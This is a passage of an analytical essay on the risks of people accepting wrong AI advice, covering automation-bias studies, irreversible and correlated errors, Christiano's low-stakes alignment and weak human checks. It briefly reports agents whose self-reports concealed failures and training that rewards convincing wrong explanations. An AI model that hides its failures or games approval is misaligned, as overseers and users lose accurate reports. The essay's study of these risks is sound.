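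This is the best evidence that people can respond well to higher stakes. But the payment and the feedback came together, so either could have caused the improvement. People also rarely get immediate feedback on a dose of medicine or a lease. Participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would follow about 830 right answers and 58 wrong ones per thousand, so at stakes ratios above about 14 they would do better to ignore it.

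Without feedback, higher stakes may make people rely more on wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease in images of imaginary creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group believed that a £4.50 bonus depended on their accuracy and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other group had a smaller bonus and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group took longer over each case but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people who try harder won't necessarily catch more errors.

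The way people earn a reward also affects their decisions. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, one kind of incentive reduced reliance on wrong advice, while another led people to pursue the reward in ways that made their decisions worse.

Doctors have more knowledge to test advice against, but they also accept errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged and half to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so,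 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large, or nearly 30 percentage points for the first-choice diagnosis. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much the correct recommendations helped, or whether the altered ones were worse than no advice. The patients were also fictitious, and physicians might check more carefully in a clinic.

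### Harm that an average hides

The break-even ratio uses the average harm of an accepted error, which depends partly on how often people discover a mistake while they can still undo it. Suppose the tenant who wrongly gives notice can withdraw it for $20 if she learns of the mistake in time, and otherwise loses her $1,500 deposit. If she learns in time in 90% of cases, the average harm is $168. Since a right answer saves her an hour worth $30, the stakes ratio is 5.6. If a convincing explanation stops her from reconsidering, and she learns in time in only half of cases, the average harm is $760 and the ratio is about 25. Approval training can therefore increase both the chance that people accept an error and the average harm when they do.

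Some errors do harm before anyone has time to reconsider. A child may have swallowed the medicine before the parent has any reason to doubt the dose. AI agents may act before anyone reads an explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists deleted files, unauthorized payments and leaked private data among the things that can go wrong.

When a loss is permanent, most people can end up badly off even if the average outcome is good. Suppose an investor stakes all her savings on an assistant's advice 100 times. Each time, she has a 99% chance of gaining 10% and a 1% chance of losing everything. Her average gain is 8.9% each time, but she has only a 37% chance of having any money left at the end.

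A model can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question. If 10,000 parents consult different pharmacists who each independently make mistakes 1% of the time, about 100 parents will be told the wrong dose for their child. If they all ask one model the same question, and it has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number is also 100. But the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, and hospitals that could treat 100 children might be unable to treat 10,000.

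Asking a second model may not help. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models often answered correctly, but all three missed the hardest question, about the vehicle one character drives.

One advantage of a repeated error is that the developer can fix it for everyone once somebody reports it. If 1 in 100 users notices the error and reports it, the first report will come after about 100 people have seen it, on average. If more convincing explanations reduce that to 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 people will see the error before anyone reports it. A sign of error therefore protects later users as well as the person who notices it, and the break-even ratio doesn't include this benefit.

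The number of errors can also grow while a model becomes more accurate. A model that handles 1,000 cases with a 2% error rate makes 20 errors. If it becomes twice as accurate and people use it for 3,000 cases, it makes 30, or 1.5 times as many. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that the errors that get past reviewers also depend on the share they detect, d:

undetected errors = number of cases × error rate × (1 − d)

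If the same reviewers have three times as many cases, they have a third as much time for each. If this lowers d from 80% to 50%, undetected errors rise from 4 to 15.

The volume of work can grow quickly where anyone can submit it. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research finding that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and that these patents were less valid on average.

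Naito argues that in fields where errors do severe harm, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. This is a good reason to limit volume if hospitals or courts can cope with only so many failures. But more errors by the model don't always mean more harm. If people who make mistakes 5% of the time would otherwise have handled the 2,000 extra cases, they would have made 100 errors, compared with the model's 20.

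### When further training can correct the errors

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, distinguishes settings by whether developers can correct errors in time. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, developers can retrain it before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes setting, even one or a few errors can do unacceptable damage before anyone can respond.

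Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, m the number of decisions a system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, to at most a fixed multiple of

ρ · m · √T

When the number of decisions, T, quadruples, this limit on total loss only doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. The most damage the system can do before retraining is ρm, the largest possible loss from one decision (ρ) times the number of decisions between retrainings (m). If a bad recipe costs at most $10 and developers retrain after every 100,000 answers, ρm is $1 million, spread across many households. If one decision could cause a disaster, ρ alone is too large, and a low average loss over later decisions does not undo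 the harm.

A setting can have a high stakes ratio without being high-stakes in this sense. The tenant's ratio was 50 in the original example. A developer's correction to how the model reads leases would come too late for her, but society can survive a few lost deposits in the meantime.

Approval training can also be harmful when the stakes are low. Christiano's argument assumes that the training signal correctly measures how good each decision was. If raters keep approving a mistaken reading of clause 14, retraining on their approval reinforces the mistake. He warns that even when every decision is small, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand." A later reviewer of his post thought that existing methods had largely solved the low-stakes problem. That is more plausible where developers can verify results than where approval is the only signal.

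### Errors that someone gains from

Accuracy is a much poorer guide to risk when errors aren't random. Suppose an assistant approves 1,000 invoices, of which 999 are for $100 and one is for $50,000. If it wrongly pays one invoice at random, the average loss is about $150. A fraudster who can cause one error will choose the $50,000 invoice. The assistant is 99.9% accurate in both cases. Checking a random tenth of the invoices would miss the fraud nine times out of ten, so the company should check the largest invoices first.

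Training can favor errors that readers miss, even when no one intends to deceive them. If an agent's reward depends on its own report, the agent gets more reward for a failure the report conceals than for one it admits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports hid failures. In such cases, errors are concentrated where the explanation is most likely to satisfy the reader.

### Whether other safeguards are enough

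Defenders of convincing explanations can reply that people seldom rely on an AI's answer alone when a mistake would do serious harm. Hospital pharmacists check doses, banks require a second signature, and courts hear from both sides. If a later check stops 99% of the wrong doses that people accept, the average harm per accepted wrong dose falls from $2,000 to $20. The stakes ratio then falls from 200 to 2, and the training is worthwhile again.

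This works only if the check catches as large a share of errors after the training as it did before. The explanation doesn't affect pharmacy software that blocks any dose above a limit for the child's weight, but it may convince a pharmacist who reads it. If she then catches 95% of the errors instead of 99%, the ratio rises back to 10, well above the break-even of 2.7.

Experts can be a weak safeguard when they see the AI's suggestion before they decide. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures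 were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Outside the laboratory, peer reviewers have missed errors that were fairly easy to verify. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Reviewers could have checked these references by looking them up.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. This weakens human oversight, in addition to the fading skills and lapses in vigilance that come with rare errors.

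The reply is stronger for organizations that control their own workload. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from his argument about volume, because the number of cases depends on the hospital's patients and better supervision may keep pace. A hospital can also have doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's and use software to enforce dose limits.

The hospital has those safeguards, but the same model may also answer a parent at home who asks about fever medicine. The parent can check the dose against the leaflet in the box, but may not bother if the explanation is convincing.
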